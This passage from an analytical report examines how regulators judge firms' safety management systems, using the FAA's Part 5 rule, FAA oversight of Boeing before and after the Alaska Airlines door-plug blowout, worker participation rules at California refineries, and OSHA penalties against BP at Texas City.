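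Several of the commenters' complaints bear on the decision, although the proposal they were responding to had kept acceptance. Some doubted that the FAA could accept and monitor new systems in time, and one called staffing in the FAA's district offices critically low. Business Aviation Insider (2024) reported that the National Business Aviation Association had also asked for enough resources to "approve and oversee thousands of new SMS programs". If inspectors are scarce, it seems reasonable to have them look at operations instead of reading revised manuals.

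Other comments support early review. Five organizations, including the National Air Transportation Association, wanted the FAA to phase in the rule for charter firms and air tours. They worried that operators would be unable to consult the agency before acceptance and oversight, and might find out too late that they had misunderstood what it wanted. The FAA declined to phase in the rule but gave these operators an extra year. It also declined to accept a private auditor's certificate as proof of compliance or to let approved outsiders carry out assessments. These measures might have provided some prior review without more government inspectors.

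For existing airlines, the change removed less than it might seem to, because the FAA had already accepted their systems once and the revisions at issue were fairly modest. But an acceptance from 2018 covers the system as it was then, and becomes weaker evidence each time the airline changes its fleet, routes or managers.

### Can prior review catch weak firms?

Prior review is attractive mainly because of its timing. A regulator that finds a hazard the firm left out can have the design changed before the plant is built, when changes are cheap and nobody is in danger. The firm also wants to start operating, which gives it a strong reason to answer questions properly. Stopping it is much harder once it has customers and a payroll.

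How much a pass shows depends on how often weak firms fail. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants are weak and reviewers pass all the good ones. If the reviewers reject half of the weak firms, 10 of the 90 that pass are weak, or 11 percent. If they reject only two, 18 of the 98 that pass are weak, or 18 percent, and an outsider has learned almost nothing from the review. A regulator could publish how often it sends plans back, which would be more informative than a list of approved firms.

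Reviewers are probably best at finding faults that show in the documents, such as a missing scenario, a safety manager without authority, or a risk estimate with no basis. They can't see whether supervisors will ignore the procedures, because the firm isn't operating yet. The factory where workers moved a coupling to the wrong tank could well have passed a review of its documents. Prior review can stop some weak firms, especially those that don't understand their own hazards, but it will miss badly managed firms that submit good documents.

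### False assurance

The argument against prior approval is that it can make everyone less careful. Customers may take approval as a guarantee. Managers may treat the approved document as finished and stop looking for what it left out. European authorities fear that a regulator might share the blame for an accident if it had approved the firm's system, and that risk could make the regulator slow to admit that it was wrong.

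The FAA tells its inspectors that acknowledging a declaration does not mean approving or accepting the safety management system, and that even approving a manual containing the system's procedures does not mean approving the system. A March 2026 order on companies that run one system across several certificates contains a similar warning, according to NATA's *Flight Standards Service and Aircraft Certification Acknowledgement* (2026). Part 5 also leaves ultimate responsibility with the accountable executive, whatever the agency has approved.

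Passengers don't read instructions to inspectors, though, and firms can advertise a declaration just as they can an approval. *Surf Air implements Part 135 safety management system* (Gollan, 2026) quoted a press release that called Southern Airways Express "one of only nine Part 135 commuter operators to have confirmed an operational SMS". A reader could easily suppose that the FAA had confirmed the system, when the airline had filed a declaration. *Flexjet Says It Meets FAA's New SMS Mandate* (Carey) reported that Flexjet, a business jet company, also announced its declaration. Both firms may have excellent systems, but dropping approval doesn't get rid of false assurance, and a declaration gives customers less reason for confidence than an approval would.

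The FAA encourages some of this confidence itself. Its page *Safety Management System (SMS)* (2026) lists greater customer confidence and eligibility for certain contracts among the benefits of joining its voluntary programme.

It is harder to show that approval makes firms take less care, since they remain legally responsible and an accident could still ruin them. A good test would compare similar firms with and without an approved system to see which kept finding and fixing new hazards. Without such a comparison, the claim is plausible but unproven.

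Concern about the regulator's own attention is better founded. The FAA's *Safety Management Oversight of Design and Production Approval Holders* (2025) tells staff to assess the maturity of most manufacturers' systems every year, and describes maturity as a significant factor in how much the agency needs to be involved. This makes sensible use of scarce inspectors if the assessments are right, but if staff overrate a firm, they may look at it less and so have fewer chances to discover the mistake. Outsiders can't easily correct them, because manufacturers only have to let the FAA see their records, and federal law protects what they provide from public disclosure.

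The value of these judgements then depends largely on whether the people making them can distinguish a good system from a well-described one. An expert panel whose report the FAA published found that Boeing's procedures reflected both the ICAO and FAA frameworks, but were not structured to ensure that all employees understood their role in the system. A reviewer who had only compared the procedures with the frameworks would have approved them.

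## Regulators' expertise and the case of Boeing

An inspector who checks whether a dust filter has a monitoring device needs to know what the device looks like. Judging whether a firm can control its own hazards is much harder. The inspector has to know the process well enough to notice what a hazard study leaves out, choose a few things out of thousands to examine, get frank answers from nervous people, and be on site often enough to see ordinary work.

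The FAA struggled with most of this at Boeing, according to *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), an audit by the US Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General. FAA policy required 54 audits of Boeing and its suppliers over three years, and the agency's inspectors carried out more than 300. But inspectors largely decided for themselves what to look at. A senior FAA official said that new inspectors often had narrow experience and chose the areas they already knew.

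The FAA also kept no record of which manufacturing processes its inspectors had examined unless they found a fault. It therefore couldn't work out how often Boeing's processes failed an audit, or which ones inspectors had never examined. Boeing had data showing which areas and shifts at its 787 assembly plant produced work that needed redoing, but FAA inspectors didn't ask for it when they rated the plant's risks.

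Auditors rarely came unannounced or outside the first shift on weekdays, although Boeing does some jobs, such as pressurizing aircraft, when fewer people are around. Final assembly of the 737 and 787 involves more than 6,800 processes. If each of the 300 audits over three years had covered a different process, they would have reached about 4 percent of the total. With so little coverage, choosing the right processes to audit matters more than adding audits.

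### Inspectors and their workload

In September 2023, 23 FAA inspectors and 11 engineers were responsible for overseeing Boeing's production, according to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025). Five of the inspectors covered the 737, whose final assembly alone has more than 2,400 processes. After the accident, the FAA set out to hire more than 15 additional inspectors for Boeing and its suppliers.

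The FAA's oversight of airlines is also thinly staffed. In February 2026 the inspector general reported on the FAA's oversight of maintenance at United Airlines. AVweb's *Audit Finds FAA Oversight Gaps At United* gives a vacancy rate of 33 percent. According to an article on the International Federation of Airworthiness website, two inspectors, one of them due to retire in 2026, covered an operation handling more than 2,000 engines. Yamat (2026) reported that the FAA had also used virtual inspections in some cases where inspectors should have gone in person.

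Chemical regulators face the same trade-off between depth and coverage, as OSHA found with its original open-ended inspections. Britain's Health and Safety Executive eases the shortage of money by charging operators of major chemical sites and offshore installations for its inspectors' time. The fees make long inspections easier to fund but give operators a reason to complain about them.

More inspectors would not be enough if they lacked the right skills. Javier de Luis, a lecturer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose sister died in one of the 737 MAX crashes, served on an expert panel that reviewed Boeing. In Cantwell's *Hearing on FAA Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Expert Panel Report* (2024), he said that the FAA would never employ the world's leading experts on each technology, because they work at companies like Boeing, but that it needs people who can talk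 to those experts and understand how the technology affects safety. This standard is more realistic than matching the firm's knowledge, but people who meet it are also valuable to the firm.

### Auditors on the firm's payroll

Regulators could use outside auditors to add expertise without hiring more civil servants. The EPA's 2024 amendments, which the agency now wants to cut back, require chemical sites that have had an accident to hire a third-party auditor. The FAA declined to rely on private auditors for Part 5.

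A good outside auditor may have seen dozens of similar plants, more than many inspectors have. But the firm usually chooses and pays the auditor, and can choose a more lenient one next time. A regulator could pick the auditor and bill the firm, but it would still need staff who could recognize a poor audit.

In aircraft manufacturing, the FAA goes further and delegates some of its checks to the manufacturer's employees. More than 1,000 people at Boeing inspect aircraft, approve designs or do related work on the agency's behalf. They know the product far better than a visiting inspector could, but they depend on Boeing for their pay and careers.

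### The system Boeing promised

In 2009 the FAA asked manufacturers what they thought of safety management systems. Boeing answered that it embraced the principles but expected the benefits to its safety and compliance "to be small". Six years later it agreed to adopt such a system as part of a settlement with the FAA that resolved allegations from 13 enforcement investigations into quality and certification lapses.

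Two 737 MAX aircraft then crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *FAA orders crack inspections for hundreds of Boeing 737 Max jets*). Investigators blamed new flight-control software that, according to de Luis, could crash the aircraft if a single sensor failed. The crashes are weak evidence of how well a working safety management system performs, because Boeing's was still under development in 2019. They are better evidence of how much a promise to adopt such a system is worth, since Boeing had made that promise nearly three years before the first crash.

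The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which extended the mandate to manufacturers, also ordered an expert review of Boeing. In December 2020 the FAA accepted Boeing's system as meeting the intent of Part 5 and ICAO's Annex 19, and Boeing began using it in June 2021. An FAA adviser told the NTSB that the agency had accepted the system because Boeing had established the necessary processes and procedures. FAA staff had also watched Boeing carry them out.

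After accepting Boeing's safety management system, the FAA did little to oversee it. None of the inspectors whom the NTSB interviewed had audited the system, and an FAA manager said that the agency had no guidance for overseeing a voluntary programme. The NTSB says in one passage that none of these inspectors had been trained to oversee such systems, and in another that most hadn't. Either way, the inspectors responsible for overseeing Boeing's factories were poorly prepared to tell whether the system worked there.

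### Four thousand pages and 250 interviews

The expert panel that Congress ordered began work in March 2023 and finished in February 2024. Its members came from NASA, the FAA, airlines, unions, universities and other manufacturers. FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* reports that they received more than 4,000 pages of documents from Boeing, analysed seven surveys by the company and two unions, and conducted more than 250 interviews at Boeing and the FAA. Each interview lasted at least an hour, and the Boeing interviewees ranged from line workers to a member of the board.

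The panel reached 27 findings. De Luis told the Cantwell hearing that Boeing's documentation "checks all the boxes". He said it was like giving a learner driver the traffic statutes instead of the driver's manual. When the panel asked workers which safety measure they were working towards, the workers could talk about production targets but didn't know of any safety targets. Tracy Dillinger, a panel member from NASA, said that 95 percent of respondents to one survey didn't know who the company's chief of safety was.

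A reader who looked for more than the required headings could also have found weaknesses in the documents:

- Boeing had revised its main safety management manual between 2022 and 2023 and described the changes only as "Major Rewrite".
- It counted how many employees had finished their training, but didn't measure whether they had learned anything.
- It had detailed procedures for evaluating decisions about product safety, but none for working out which business decisions affected safety.

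The last gap is the most serious, because decisions about hiring, schedules and suppliers can create hazards even when the aircraft's design doesn't change. The panel also calculated from Boeing's public pay documents that product safety accounted for about 4 percent of executives' annual bonus award for 2022.

The panel's evidence has limits. Some interviewees said that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them, and the panel acknowledged that quality problems reported in the news during its work had amplified its concerns. The panel also had no comparison group, so workers at a safer manufacturer might have been just as puzzled by questions about safety measures. But such widespread ignorance is hard to reconcile with a system that is supposed to depend on what employees notice and report.

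### Four missing bolts

The panel was still at work on January 5, 2024, when Alaska Airlines flight 1282 took off from Portland, Oregon. About six minutes later, a plug filling an unused door opening came off the 737, leaving a hole in the side of the cabin. Eight people had minor injuries. Four bolts that should have held the plug in place were missing.

The NTSB traced the missing bolts to Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. The plug was opened there on September 18, 2023, so that workers could repair nearby rivets, and closed the next day without the bolts. Boeing's procedure required a removal record whenever workers disturbed a part that had already passed inspection. The record would have listed the steps for reinstalling the bolts and triggered another inspection. Because nobody created one, the plug was not inspected again.

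The removal procedure was more than 50 pages long and listed more exceptions than cases in which workers needed a record. Boeing had substantially revised it 11 times in ten years. Between 2018 and 2023, it had come up in 16 compliance issues, nine that Boeing disclosed to the FAA and seven that the FAA raised. The FAA had accepted Boeing's attempts to fix it. In the year to September 2023, FAA inspectors completed 76 audits at Renton and recorded 68 alleged violations, but did not specifically mention the procedure in any of them.

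Boeing had begun to deal with the problem through its safety management system. In June 2023, partly because of the recurring errors, it started a formal risk assessment of parts removals. The assessment was still unfinished when workers opened the plug three months later, and Boeing didn't issue a revised procedure until June 2024. The NTSB concluded that the system "did not proactively identify the risk" of the error that occurred. The record also supports the criticism that Boeing had identified a bad procedure through the system but was too slow to fix it.

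Boeing had also missed a hazard in its own workforce. It lost many experienced workers during the pandemic and then hired quickly in 2022, taking on many people with no manufacturing experience. The head of the 737 programme estimated that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen from nearly 50 percent to 25 or 30 percent over a decade. A safety management system should have made Boeing assess the risks of this change, but Boeing did not assess them. No one on the door team on duty when the plug was opened had ever opened one.

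Investigators asked 15 production staff and contractors about safety management. None could explain what a safety management system was, and most thought "safety culture" meant preventing workplace injuries, a confusion shared by outsiders who judge a refinery by its injury rate. These interviews are weaker evidence against Boeing's system than the history of the removal procedure, because the sample was small, knowing the right term would not have led anyone to reinstall the bolts, and some of the workers did know how to report a concern.

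The NTSB planned a wider survey of Boeing's safety culture for October 2024, but postponed it because of a strike and later dropped it, so it could not say whether workers had been under improper pressure when they built the aircraft. The NTSB news release *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) described the safety management system as "inadequate" and lacking formal FAA oversight. The final report used the milder word "immature".

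### Which method could have found it?

The panel's interviews and surveys showed that Boeing's safety management system had not reached many of the people who were supposed to use it. Comparing Boeing's manuals with the rules did not expose this weakness, because the manuals largely matched the rules. Someone could have done the same interviews in 2021, soon after the FAA accepted the system. But the interviews were a poor way to predict which part of production would fail, and none of the panel's 27 findings concerned parts removal.

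The accident pointed to the exact failure, but inspectors could have found it without an accident by comparing one procedure's revisions with employees' complaints, Boeing's disclosures and the FAA's own citations. Employees filed 35 reports about the removal procedure between January 2019 and April 2024, some of them after the accident. The NTSB found that the FAA's records and audit planning were badly suited to spotting repeated problems of this kind. FAA policy also called for staff to destroy records of violations five years after closing a case, unless they needed them longer.

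Hindsight makes this search look easier than it was. People complain about many procedures in a large factory, and it is hard to say how much this one stood out without knowing how many complaints the others received. Still, an inspector with a week at Renton would have learned more from studying the ten most troublesome procedures than from rereading the safety manual.

### Was it only a voluntary system?

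Supporters of mandates can reply, with some justification, that Boeing's system was voluntary and so doesn't test how a mandated one would work. The FAA didn't inspect the system because no regulation required it, and Boeing was waiting for the final rule before it finished fitting the system into 737 production. The NTSB expects the new requirement, with FAA oversight, to make Boeing develop its system fully.

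Calling Boeing's safety management system "voluntary" is generous, because the company agreed to it to settle enforcement cases. The FAA had also judged the system against much the same standards that now bind manufacturers. The FAA's acceptance was supposed to show that the system met those standards, but it turned out to be weak evidence that production workers were using it.

The reply also leaves out a management system that was already mandatory at Boeing. Federal rules require every aircraft manufacturer to run a quality system with 15 elements, including control of manufacturing processes, internal audits and corrective action. The FAA had approved Boeing's quality manual and audited the quality system in June 2023, three months before the bolts went missing. The removal procedure was part of that system. A quality system is narrower than a safety management system because its purpose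 is to make each aircraft match its design, but a legal mandate and regular audits did not make it work.

Airlines provide another test, because their safety management systems have been mandatory for years. Bloomberg Government's *FAA Resources ‘Insufficient’ to Oversee United Safety Risks* (2026) reported that the FAA still hadn't carried out all the recommendations made since 2019 for improving its reviews of these systems. Inspectors had difficulty accessing United's safety management data. AirlineGeeks' *Watchdog Faults FAA’s Oversight of United’s Maintenance Practices* attributed this partly to the airline's reluctance and partly to inspectors not having learned how to get the data.

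A mandate gives inspectors the legal right to examine a company's safety management system, but it doesn't give them the time or skill to do so. At Boeing, they also lacked guidance. The expert panel doubted the FAA's ability to oversee the expanded rules effectively and recommended a plan for training its engineers and inspectors. Boeing's case therefore shows mainly that a regulator's acceptance of a system proves little without follow-up, and it is weaker evidence about whether mandates work.

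### Boeing and the FAA in late 2026

Boeing has changed some of the practices behind the accident. A new member of the 737 door team must now perform each listed task ten times under supervision. An unfinished 737 may not move to the next position in the factory until workers have completed certain jobs, unless Boeing has assessed the risk and planned how to manage it. An inspector can check both changes on the factory floor, which makes them better evidence of competence than a new policy.

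The FAA has also returned some of its authority to Boeing. In 2019 it had taken over the final certification of every 737 MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for every 787. In August 2023, a month before the bolts went missing, FAA officials asked their superiors to let Boeing resume this work, citing steadily improving quality. The inspector general later found that the agency's own data showed a decline, according to a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee.

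The FAA used a better test the next time. From September 2025, Boeing and FAA inspectors alternated weeks performing the final checks, and the FAA found that the two groups were reaching similar results. It returned full responsibility to Boeing in July 2026 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). The comparison is good evidence that Boeing's inspectors were no more lenient than the government's. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the company, because both groups were checking finished aircraft and could have missed the same hidden fault.

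Outside scrutiny of Boeing and the FAA continues. *Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Boeing had paid a penalty for production and safety violations on the 737. Boeing must still pass an FAA audit before it can deliver aircraft from a new 737 assembly line, according to *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026). In November, the inspector general opened another audit, this one of how the FAA oversees manufacturers and their suppliers. The inspector general had last audited supplier oversight in 2008.

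Boeing now faces another change in its workforce. Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026) reported that Boeing was preparing to cut about 2,500 jobs, or 5 percent of its commercial aircraft workforce, through attrition and layoffs. Part 5 doesn't require Boeing to have a working safety management system until May 2027, but an FAA inspector could already ask whether anyone has assessed the risks of these cuts and which shifts will lose the people who know how to do unusual tasks.

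## Worker participation and confidential reporting

Boeing employees complained about the removal procedure because they had to use it. Workers know which steps their colleagues skip, which alarms nobody trusts, and what happens on a night shift when the right part isn't in the store. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), which explains proposed changes to the state's refinery rules, likewise says that employees who work on site and know the task are often best placed to explain how people carry out procedures in practice.

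Firms also find testimony harder to fake than documents. One consultant can write a convincing procedure in a week, but coaching forty operators on four shifts to describe a practice that doesn't exist would take much longer, and an inspector could still ask a question nobody had rehearsed. Researchers had to talk to Australian miners to learn that they were filling in their safety cards at home.

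Testimony has its own weaknesses. Workers are better witnesses to whether people use the controls than to whether the controls are good enough. An operator may know that colleagues bypass an alarm but not that a relief valve is too small, which takes a calculation to discover. Testimony can also be biased, because some workers hold grudges and a union in the middle of pay talks may want management to look bad.

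### What the rules give workers

OSHA's process safety management standard requires employers to consult workers but not to take their advice. *Employee Participation* (2004), from a US Department of Energy handbook, notes that OSHA's enforcement actions showed the agency expected employers to consult workers on every element of the standard, including the participation plan.

California went much further after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, which led 15,000 people to seek medical attention, according to LAist's *After refinery explosions, California lawmakers move to preserve safety rules*. The state's 2017 rule, set out in the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries*, gives workers a role in every phase of hazard analyses, incident investigations and reviews of changes, including staffing cuts. The union at a unionized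 refinery may choose which employees join the teams. A refinery can reject a team's recommendation only by showing in writing that the analysis contains material errors, that the recommendation is irrelevant to process safety, or that it is infeasible for reasons beyond cost alone.

The European Union's Seveso III Directive is vaguer. It requires the safety management system to address the involvement of employees, and of subcontracted staff who are important for safety. Article 12 also requires upper-tier operators to consult their personnel when they draw up internal emergency plans. The FAA's Part 5 requires a confidential way for employees to report hazards and suggest solutions, but it doesn't require employers to include them on any team.

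| Rule | Part in hazard studies | Authority to stop work | Reporting hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSM | Consultation, and access to the results | None in the standard | No channel required |
| California refinery rule | Places on the teams | Workers may refuse dangerous tasks, and a unit's operator may shut it down | Anonymous, with a written reply to written reports within 30 days |
| Seveso III | "Involvement", without a set form | None in the directive | A system for reporting major accidents and near misses |
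| Part 5 | None specified | None in Part 5, though other rules give a pilot the final say over a flight | Confidential, "without concern of reprisal" |

California's stop-work authority has three levels. Any worker, including a contractor's employee, may refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm. Any worker may also recommend that the operator in charge shut down a unit because of a process hazard. That operator may do so without asking a manager.

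Refineries must document each shutdown made under this authority and each recommendation to shut down, which gives inspectors a useful record. If an old refinery has no entries for five years, that may mean nothing went wrong, or it may mean its operators don't believe they are allowed to stop production. An inspector could ask a few operators when they last considered a shutdown.

Federal rules may not follow California's. In 2017 the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, was urging OSHA to add stop-work authority to PSM, according to the board's *Process Safety Management Fact Sheet*. OSHA hasn't done so. The EPA included stop-work authority and anonymous reporting in its 2024 amendments but now proposes to rescind both, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *EPA Proposes Rollback of Chemical Accident Prevention Rules*. Beveridge & Diamond say the change would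 generally return the EPA's participation rules to OSHA's level.

### Confidential or anonymous?

The FAA added the words "without concern of reprisal" to Part 5 in 2024 because Congress had ordered it to do so for manufacturers. The agency said it had always meant the reporting system to be non-punitive. Several commenters worried that firms would be unable to punish an employee who reported their own malicious act. The FAA answered that firms can still discipline people for unacceptable behaviour, such as wilful disregard of procedures. Employees are therefore protected from punishment for making a report, but not necessarily for conduct they admit in it.

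Firms may accept anonymous reports instead of confidential ones. The FAA didn't require them to, because nobody can ask an unknown reporter which aircraft it was or what happened next. But confidentiality offers little protection in a small firm. If one of a charter operator's four employees reports that the chief pilot flies tired, the chief pilot can probably guess who it was. The FAA acknowledged this difficulty but still told small firms to establish policies on confidentiality and reprisal.

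### Who chooses the workers' representatives?

In 2019 the Western States Petroleum Association, which represents the oil industry, filed two lawsuits against California's refinery rule. It argued that the rule was unclear and unnecessary, and that federal labour law overrode it. It complained in part that the state had given unions rights they would normally have to win by bargaining. California settled in 2024 and agreed to propose amendments.

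Under the proposal, a refinery would have provided "effective participation" if it gave advance notice of a safety activity and considered the input of those who took part. It could have gone ahead if the union failed to pick someone. The refinery's written participation plan, rather than the union, would have determined how employees joined the teams. Workers' representatives would have had to be on site and qualified for the task.

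The on-site requirement makes some sense, since workers at the plant know it best. But it would have excluded a union's outside specialist, who may have seen the same fault at three other refineries. The change in who picks the team members matters more to an outsider judging the firm. If management helps choose the operator on a hazard analysis team, that operator's silence is poor evidence that the analysis is sound. Advance notice is also very easy to document, and a refinery could send every invitation on time while ignoring what people said at the meeting.

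Companies and unions had already disagreed about what participation means. The United Steelworkers' *California Regulators Fine Refiners for Not Involving Workers in Process Safety Management* reported one lawyer's view that refiners only had to let workers review and comment on proposals. Kim Nibarger, who led the union's oil bargaining programme, replied that the rules called for workers and managers to develop the plans together.

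In September 2026 the state's standards board unanimously rejected the amendments, as Occupational Health & Safety's *California Board Rejects Changes to Refinery Worker Safety Rules* (2026) reported, so the 2017 requirements stand, though they may not be secure. The regulators had warned that leaving the rule unchanged would lead to more litigation, and California's environmental agency had already amended its companion rule. SB 966, a bill to write the workers' rights into statute, went to the legislature's inactive file on August 31, according to CalMatters.

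### Interviews, walkarounds and old reports

American law lets OSHA's inspectors question employees in private. It also entitles a representative of the workers to accompany the inspector. This person can point out problems that an inspector with only a day or two in an unfamiliar plant might miss, such as a pump that has failed twice since spring.

Plants without a union often have no obvious employee representative. OSHA's *Worker Walkaround Representative Designation Process* (2024) clarified whom employees may choose. The agency's guidance allows an outsider to join the inspection if there is good cause, according to *OSHA Can Assign Employee Inspection Reps Outside of the Company*, from the construction trade group ARTBA. The outsider could be a union official or a safety specialist.

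Employers object to having outsiders on their property. According to a legal complaint published by the National Association of Manufacturers, OSHA had for half a century limited the right to accompany inspectors to the employer's own workers, apart from experts whom an inspector reasonably needed. Bloomberg Government's *States Caught in Crosshairs of Biden-Era Worker Inspection Suit* reported that the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups had asked a federal court in Texas to vacate the rule allowing outsiders to take part. At a chemical inspection, an outsider who knows the process might be more useful than a second inspector, though one with no knowledge of it would add little.

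Workers can also cause an inspection. Until 2024, OSHA's enforcement directive was *29 CFR 1910.119, Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals* (1994). Under it, a formal complaint about process safety in certain high-accident industries led inspectors to screen all of the plant's PSM programmes for obvious violations, so one worker's complaint could expose other problems too. If inspectors found major deficiencies, they had to consider a full inspection.

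The same directive allowed inspectors without special chemical training to judge employee participation, but not hazard analyses. This saved scarce experts for the harder work. But an inspector who doesn't understand the process can confirm that managers held a meeting without realizing that they dismissed the most important suggestion.

Checking old hazard reports may be the best use of an inspector's time, because it shows how managers responded to what workers reported. California refineries must keep the written reports and their replies. An inspector can pick reports at random and examine the equipment to see whether anyone fixed it. If a refinery has ignored one report in five, an inspector who traces ten reports has an 11 percent chance of finding no ignored reports, while one who traces twenty has a chance of about 1 percent. This test is strong and takes little effort, but it can't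 detect hazards that workers were afraid to report.

### Does participation prevent accidents?

The best quantitative evidence comes from studies of unions and safety committees, mostly on ordinary injuries. *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries* (Reilly, Paci and Holl, 1995) compared British manufacturing workplaces using a 1990 survey. Workplaces where unions appointed all the worker members of a joint safety committee had 5.7 fewer injuries per 1,000 employees than those where management alone decided on safety.

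In *Coal Mine Safety*, Morantz (2013) studied American underground coal mines from 1993 to 2010. Unionization was associated with 14 to 32 percent fewer traumatic injuries and 29 to 83 percent fewer deaths, yet union mines reported more injuries overall. Morantz's explanation is that union and nonunion mines probably report injuries differently, since a miner can hide a sore back much more easily than a crushed hand. If that is right, a mine may record few minor injuries because its workers don't report them, rather than because it is safer.

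Neither study was an experiment, and mines and factories with unions differ from others in age, size and management. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they can measure. Unions also do more than take part in safety work, so their effect is not the same as that of a participation plan written to satisfy a regulator. Most deaths in coal mines happen one or two at a time, so even the fall in deaths is weak evidence about the risk of explosions.

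Evidence from California's own rule is weaker. The state's regulators wrote in 2025 that refineries had made "significant improvements in safety performance" while complying with it, but they gave no figures and admitted that significant upsets continued. In October 2025 an explosion and fire struck Chevron's refinery in El Segundo. The rule also introduced new kinds of hazard analysis and other requirements at the same time, so even a clear improvement would be hard to attribute to worker participation. Participation probably helps where managers listen, but nobody has shown how much a legal duty to consult adds.

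### Why workers stay quiet

In 1992 an official of a chemical workers' union in Kansas wrote to OSHA about a plant where managers had ordered senior operators to write step-by-step procedures for their units. Managers had threatened to discipline or fire members who questioned the order or hesitated. OSHA (1993) replied that the participation rule was meant to create a cooperative environment in which information flowed both ways, and that employers had to consider carefully how to involve workers. It didn't say whether the threats broke the rule. On paper, the plant would have looked like a model of participation because experienced operators were writing its procedures.

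The law forbids retaliation for safety complaints, but a worker who loses a job over one generally has only 30 days to file with OSHA, and then must wait while the agency investigates. Retaliation such as a bad shift or a poor rating may also be too subtle to prove. The expert panel on Boeing found that employees who did checks for the FAA were still vulnerable to retaliation through their pay and furlough ranking.

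Contractors have even more reason to keep quiet, because a plant can ask their employer to send someone else next time. They often do the maintenance, so they see corroded pipes and missing bolts that the plant's own operators don't. California extends its stop-work and reporting rights to them. The Seveso requirement on emergency plans covers relevant long-term subcontractors, but not a crew that arrives for a two-week shutdown.

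A reporting system needs people to read the reports as well as submit them. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs with FAA funding, received more than 106,000 reports in 2023, or about 290 a day, according to the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024). The National Academies consider voluntary reports a vital source of data because people throughout aviation can notice and describe things that instruments miss. But NASA removes identifying details before it publishes the reports, which makes it hard to investigate a particular incident.

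Sending more reports to the regulator doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on them. When the FAA proposed that manufacturers submit summaries of employee reports every six months, MARPA, an association of aircraft parts makers, said it was unclear what the agency should do with them. Other commenters feared that employees would report less if they expected regulatory scrutiny. The FAA kept the requirement because Congress required it to.

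NASA has one advantage over a company's own reporting system because it doesn't employ the pilots who write to it. Part 5 doesn't require a firm to keep investigations separate from the managers who decide on pay and promotion, so a mechanic's report about rushed inspections could go to the manager who ordered the rush and will write the mechanic's next review. California partly addresses this problem by requiring refineries to assess their safety culture every five years, with a workers' representative on the team, and to check that bonus schemes don't discourage people from reporting hazards. An inspector elsewhere could start by asking who reads the reports first and what that person's bonus depends on.

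## Penalties and orders to stop operating

Whether a mechanic's report leads to a repair depends partly on the consequences the firm faces for ignoring it. A regulator that finds a bad safety management system before anyone is hurt can make those consequences more serious by fining the firm or ordering it to stop operating.

| Regime | Fines | Stopping work | Who decides to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
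| PSM | Up to $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a willful or repeated one | Only for an imminent danger | A federal court |
| Seveso III | Set by each country | Compulsory if the operator's measures are "seriously deficient" | The competent authority, subject to appeal |
| FAA rules | Civil penalties | Suspending or revoking a certificate, or limiting production | The FAA |

The OSHA figures are the maximums for 2026 given in *2026 OSHA Civil Penalties Update* (Gilmore, 2026). They are unchanged from 2025 because the government shutdown prevented statisticians from producing the October price index that the law uses to adjust fines.

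A firm with up to 25 workers can get a 70 percent reduction in its fine because of its size, which could bring the top fine for a serious violation below $5,000. That may be fair to a small roofing company, but it is a poor fit for chemical sites, because the damage a chlorine tank can do doesn't depend on how many people work there.

A firm that leaves a cited fault uncorrected faces a further $16,550 a day, generally for no more than 30 days, so the daily penalties for one fault would normally total at most $496,500.

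OSHA needs a federal court order to close a plant under *Procedures to Counteract Imminent Dangers*, a section of the agency's founding statute published by GovInfo. The Secretary of Labor must request the order from a district court. The danger must be one that could well kill or seriously injure someone immediately, or before ordinary enforcement could remove it. An inspector who finds such a danger tells the workers and the employer, and recommends that the Secretary go to court. If the Secretary arbitrarily refuses, workers at risk can sue to force the Secretary to act.

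This procedure suits a pressure vessel that is about to burst. It is much less useful against a refinery whose hazard study is shallow or whose managers ignore recommendations, because nobody can say that either fault will soon kill someone. For most failures of a management system, OSHA has to rely on citations and fines.

### What BP paid at Texas City

OSHA fined BP $21,361,500 in September 2005, six months after the explosion that killed 15 people at its Texas City refinery. The US Department of Energy's *Texas City Refinery Update* (2006) called it the largest fine OSHA had ever levied. In a settlement, BP also agreed to have an independent auditor evaluate its process safety management and to carry out all the auditor's feasible recommendations within four years.

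In July 2007 OSHA fined BP another $92,000 after finding conditions at the refinery similar to those behind the explosion, as EHS Today's *OSHA Gets Heavy With BP's Texas City Plant* (2007) reported. In January 2008 the top of a pressure vessel blew off and killed an employee. Three contract workers also died at the refinery between 2006 and 2008, in accidents involving a scissor lift, a light circuit and a front-end loader.

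A longer inspection began in May 2009 and led OSHA to propose $87.4 million in penalties that October. According to the US Department of Labor, OSHA's parent department, $56.7 million of this was for 270 failures to do what BP had promised in 2005, each penalized at the daily maximum of $7,000 for 30 days. The other $30.7 million was for 439 new violations, or about $70,000 each. OSHA classed these as willful, meaning that the employer intentionally disregarded the law or was plainly indifferent to safety.

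Both sums were later reduced. According to OSHA's *BP History Fact Sheet*, the agency had mistakenly counted 29 of the failures twice, and correcting this reduced the first sum to $50.6 million. BP contested the allegations before an independent review commission, but in August 2010 it agreed to pay the corrected amount in full.

BP and OSHA did not settle most of the willful citations until July 2012. *Remarks of Jordan Barab* (Barab, 2012) reports that, of the 439 citations, 57 remained willful, OSHA withdrew 110, and most of the rest moved to other categories. BP paid $13 million to settle 409 of them, less than half of what OSHA had first proposed for those items. The remaining 30 concerned what good engineering practice required of certain relief valves, and the two sides left that dispute for later.

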